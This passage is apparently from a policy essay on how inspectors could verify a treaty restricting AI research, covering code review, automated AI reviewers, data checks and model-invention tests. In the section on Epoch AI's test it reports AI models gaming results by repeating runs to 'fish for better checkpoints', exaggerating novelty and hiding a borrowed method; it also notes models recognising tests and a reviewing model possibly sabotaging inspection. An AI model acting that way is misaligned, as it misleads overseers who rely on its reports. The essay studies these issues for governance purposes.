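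## Whether inspectors could recognise a restricted method

Even if every government agreed on what the treaty meant, inspectors would have to apply it to programs, datasets and research plans. Aaron Scher's June 2026 paper is the fullest study of how they might do so. Scher lists 28 mechanisms: eight for exposing secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher leaves open which research a treaty should restrict, though that choice largely determines how hard the inspectors' job would be.

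### How the definition changes the inspector's job

A ban on all new training would be the easiest to check, but any narrower rule requires a judgement about the method itself.

| What the treaty forbids | What an inspector must find out | When good evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| All new training | Whether chips are training a model or only running one | While the chips are working |
| Unlisted methods in large runs | Whether every method in the code is on the list | Before the run |
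| Any improvement to a method | Whether a change helps at all | After small experiments |
| "Dramatic" savings in computing power | How much a change saves at large scale | After large experiments |
| Research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence | Where the research will lead | Perhaps years later |

To decide whether an unfamiliar optimiser in a company's code saves a "dramatic" amount of computing power, inspectors would have to train models with and without it. Tests on small models might be misleading, because some gains grow with scale. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, two runs of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $140,000. The technical body could afford that, but it would be carrying out the next stage of the research it was investigating, and would have to keep the results secret.

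Even mechanisms that rely on people's honesty depend on how the treaty defines restricted research. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions of a company should regularly sign a statement that it has no such research under way or planned. They could sign with confidence if the treaty banned all new training, but if it banned research that would materially advance towards superintelligence, they would have to predict what their company's research would lead to. Whistleblowers would have the same difficulty, unless they were reporting a hidden data centre, which would be suspicious whatever it was running.

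### Comparing training code with a list

Under the report draft, inspectors would check that each run between the two FLOP thresholds used only listed techniques. Scher proposes a similar check, in which developers submit the code for training on monitored chips and reviewers confirm that each algorithm was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Scher considers this one of the most valuable mechanisms because it would stop people from applying the results of small experiments elsewhere to training on the largest clusters, though it would not reveal the experiments themselves.

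The reviewer has to decide whether two programs use the same method, and comparing the text of the code won't settle it. One common way to write momentum, which Muon also uses, is

M ← μM + G

where G holds the latest slopes. Another programmer might write

M ← μM + (1 − μ)G

and use a step size 1/(1 − μ) times as large, which is 20 times when μ is 0.95. If M starts at zero, both programs make exactly the same changes to the parameters. The code and the settings differ, but the method is the same. By contrast, deleting the one line that orthogonalises M turns Muon into ordinary momentum, which is decades old. The reviewer therefore has to understand what the code does, and then decide how large a difference makes a new method.

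It is also unclear who must have known about a method for it to count as existing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep many of their methods secret, so a technique one of them had used for years could look new to an inspector. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method as evidence of restricted research, but that inference only works if companies have disclosed their existing methods. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed record of each company's code, which inspectors could audit later. If companies started such a record on the day the treaty took effect, they could prove, without publishing a disputed method, that they already had it.

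### Automated review that reports only a verdict

Companies would not want inspectors from rival governments to read their code. Scher proposes having an AI examine the code, experiment logs and research documents instead, and report only a finding such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm". Programmers already use similar software to look for bugs and security flaws.

The reviewing model would have to judge novelty and importance, and current models are weaker at judgement than at tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had models design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that others at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found none of the tests useful.

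False alarms would undermine the secrecy that makes this mechanism attractive. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes to its code each working day and the model wrongly flags one in 1,000 (both figures are invented), which comes to about 500 false alarms a year. A person would have to look into each one, probably by reading the code. If nobody did, the company could not contest a mistaken verdict, and a suspicious government would have no reason to believe a verdict that cleared the company.

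Scher adds that outside inspectors would need to confirm that the review happened every time it should. They would also need to trust the reviewing model to be competent, to resist manipulation and not to sabotage the inspection.

### Research plans

Advance review would catch some restricted research before it began. High-risk organisations and researchers would register their plans, and the technical body would decide whether each project could produce a restricted method. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

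The precedents Scher cites involve easier predictions. An ethics board asks whether a study might harm its participants, and a drug regulator reviews a trial of a particular drug. A treaty reviewer would have to predict what other people might do with a result nobody has obtained yet. Research plans may also change. A researcher who registers a study of why training sometimes becomes unstable might find that the remedy is a better optimiser, so the treaty would need to specify when a project has changed enough to require a new review.

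Registration would still be useful if the reviewers' predictions were poor, because inspectors can tell whether a project was registered even if they cannot tell whether it advances towards superintelligence. Scher expects registration to prevent accidental violations and to make deliberate ones harder to excuse. A researcher whose project was approved by mistake would not be to blame, whereas one who avoided registration would have broken a clear rule.

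Pre-publication review, another of Scher's mechanisms, would happen after the experiments, when reviewers could examine a definite method and some measurements. By then the researchers would already know how the method worked, so the review could only limit who else learned about it.

### Training data

Inspectors who review training data have to decide whether a developer has shown them the data it really used, and whether the developer used a forbidden method to improve it. Researchers have proposed ways to check the first, though Scher thinks they need more work. The second is difficult because the treaty would have to define which methods of improving data are forbidden.

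No person could read all the data. DeepSeek-R1's 14.8 trillion training tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, which would take about 84,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. To enforce the limits on data that Scher suggests, software could estimate how much of the text a model had written, or sort the text by subject. But neither method measures whether the data has become better for training.

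A limit on AI-written text could also leave some data improvements unrestricted. DeepSeek improved the data for V4.1-Flash partly by removing the output of weaker models, which would have made such a limit easier to meet. A developer that chose better human-written textbooks would also comply. Yet in Patel and Han's experiments, better text saved more computing power than better model designs did. The changes hardest for inspectors to classify may therefore be among the most important.

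Scher also suggests testing finished models for gains in capability that their developers cannot explain. This would avoid having to define a data improvement or any other method. If a model did much better than earlier ones trained with the same computing power, something must have changed. But researchers can't reliably predict how capable a model should be, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A better scaffold can also raise scores without any restricted research. Scher concludes that a surprising result could justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

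### Few experts and small experiments

One of the two main reasons MIRI's researchers are optimistic is that few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues note a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to its development. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also pay the researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center has done for former Soviet weapons scientists since 1994. That would not require an exact definition of restricted research.

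The second reason is that researchers often need large tests to find out which ideas are worth keeping, and large tests are easier to detect.

Scher also guesses informally that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, from threefold a year, they would fall to between about 1% and 12% a year. Even at 12%, efficiency would grow only about ninefold over 20 years, which governments could offset by lowering the FLOP limits. But progress may not slow in proportion to effort, especially if the people who stop are the least productive.

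The main reason for doubt is that small experiments are hard to detect. Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A precise definition would not help inspectors find an experiment they did not know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify research restrictions.

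### When a model does the research

MIRI's definition exempts prompting but covers optimisers, and asking a chatbot to invent an optimiser involves both. The exemption is better read as protecting prompting techniques but not everything people use them to produce. On that reading, someone who asks a model for a more efficient optimiser is doing restricted research, just as if they had asked a colleague.

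The legal consequences are harder to decide when nobody asked for a new method. An engineer might ask a model why a training program is slow, and the model might fix it with an optimiser nobody has seen before. The engineer may not realise that the optimiser is new. A treaty could require people to report such discoveries once they recognise them, as the MIRI drafts do for accidental discoveries by human researchers, but it would be unfair to punish the engineer for asking the original question.

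A more serious gap is that the book draft exempts improvements to the scaffold around a research model because they change no parameters. The exemption applies even if the improved system goes on to invent many restricted methods. The report draft's general test might cover this work.

"AI research" also includes many activities. A taxonomy by Epoch AI divides the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. A treaty that restricted AI systems from doing research would have to specify whether it covers a model that only fixes bugs or runs someone else's experiments. Software that scanned people's requests would have to make the same distinction with less information, since a request to fix one loop in a program reveals little about the wider project.

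### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training method by themselves. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a single graphics chip, or the equivalent on several, and no internet access. Each model had to devise a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

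GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's figure would be 35% without an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Sol also seems to have borrowed from methods it had already learned.

The models' reports would have misled an inspector. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both exaggerated how new their methods were. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, had probably learned about SDPO during training. It did better by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention it in its account. Inspectors who relied on such reports could mistake an old method for a new one, or fail to learn where a method came from.

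*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

### Newer evidence from Anthropic

AI can speed up human researchers long before it can replace them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Under MIRI's book draft, finding a generally useful way to make such a program faster could be restricted research.

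METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result, because METR was studying people and models working together. The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

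That uncertainty matters for treaty drafters who might hope to define "dramatically" with a number, as Anthropic's safety policy already does. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold, whereas the company said only that it might do so imminently. METR's range extends well above and below that threshold.

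METR had more access to Anthropic than most outside inspectors could expect, but it could publish little of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. Treaty inspectors would have the same problem, because evidence that a method is powerful may also show how to use it.

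### If models become better at inventing methods

Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if progress has doubled. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if computing power is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

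With the same computing power, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

By this rough formula, a treaty that cut computing power for experiments to a hundredth would reduce the rate of discovery to a tenth. If AI then made researchers ten times as productive, the rate would recover to about a third of its original level. The same gain would also cancel out the fall in human effort to 10% that Scher hopes for.

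If models could match SDPO without human help, the scarcity of experts would no longer protect the treaty. Scher notes that most AI research currently needs both experts and computing power, but would then need only computing power. Epoch AI's allowance of 3,000 chip-hours is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. That total is below MIRI's lowest threshold, but it excludes the computing power needed to run the model doing the research.

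Inspectors would then have to control which models people could run and what they used them for. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect the training of a new model than dangerous uses of an existing one. Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring human researchers. However, it would still expose users' requests.

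Scher suggests allowing chips to run only approved models, and keeping new models bad at AI research. For example, a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require a low score on tests of research ability. But nobody can yet determine the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe to approve.

A test like Epoch AI's also needs a good method that the model has never seen. Epoch AI can replace SDPO with a newer method, but a treaty that stopped most research into training methods would also stop the supply of new ones. The technical body would have to keep some methods unpublished and use them only for testing.
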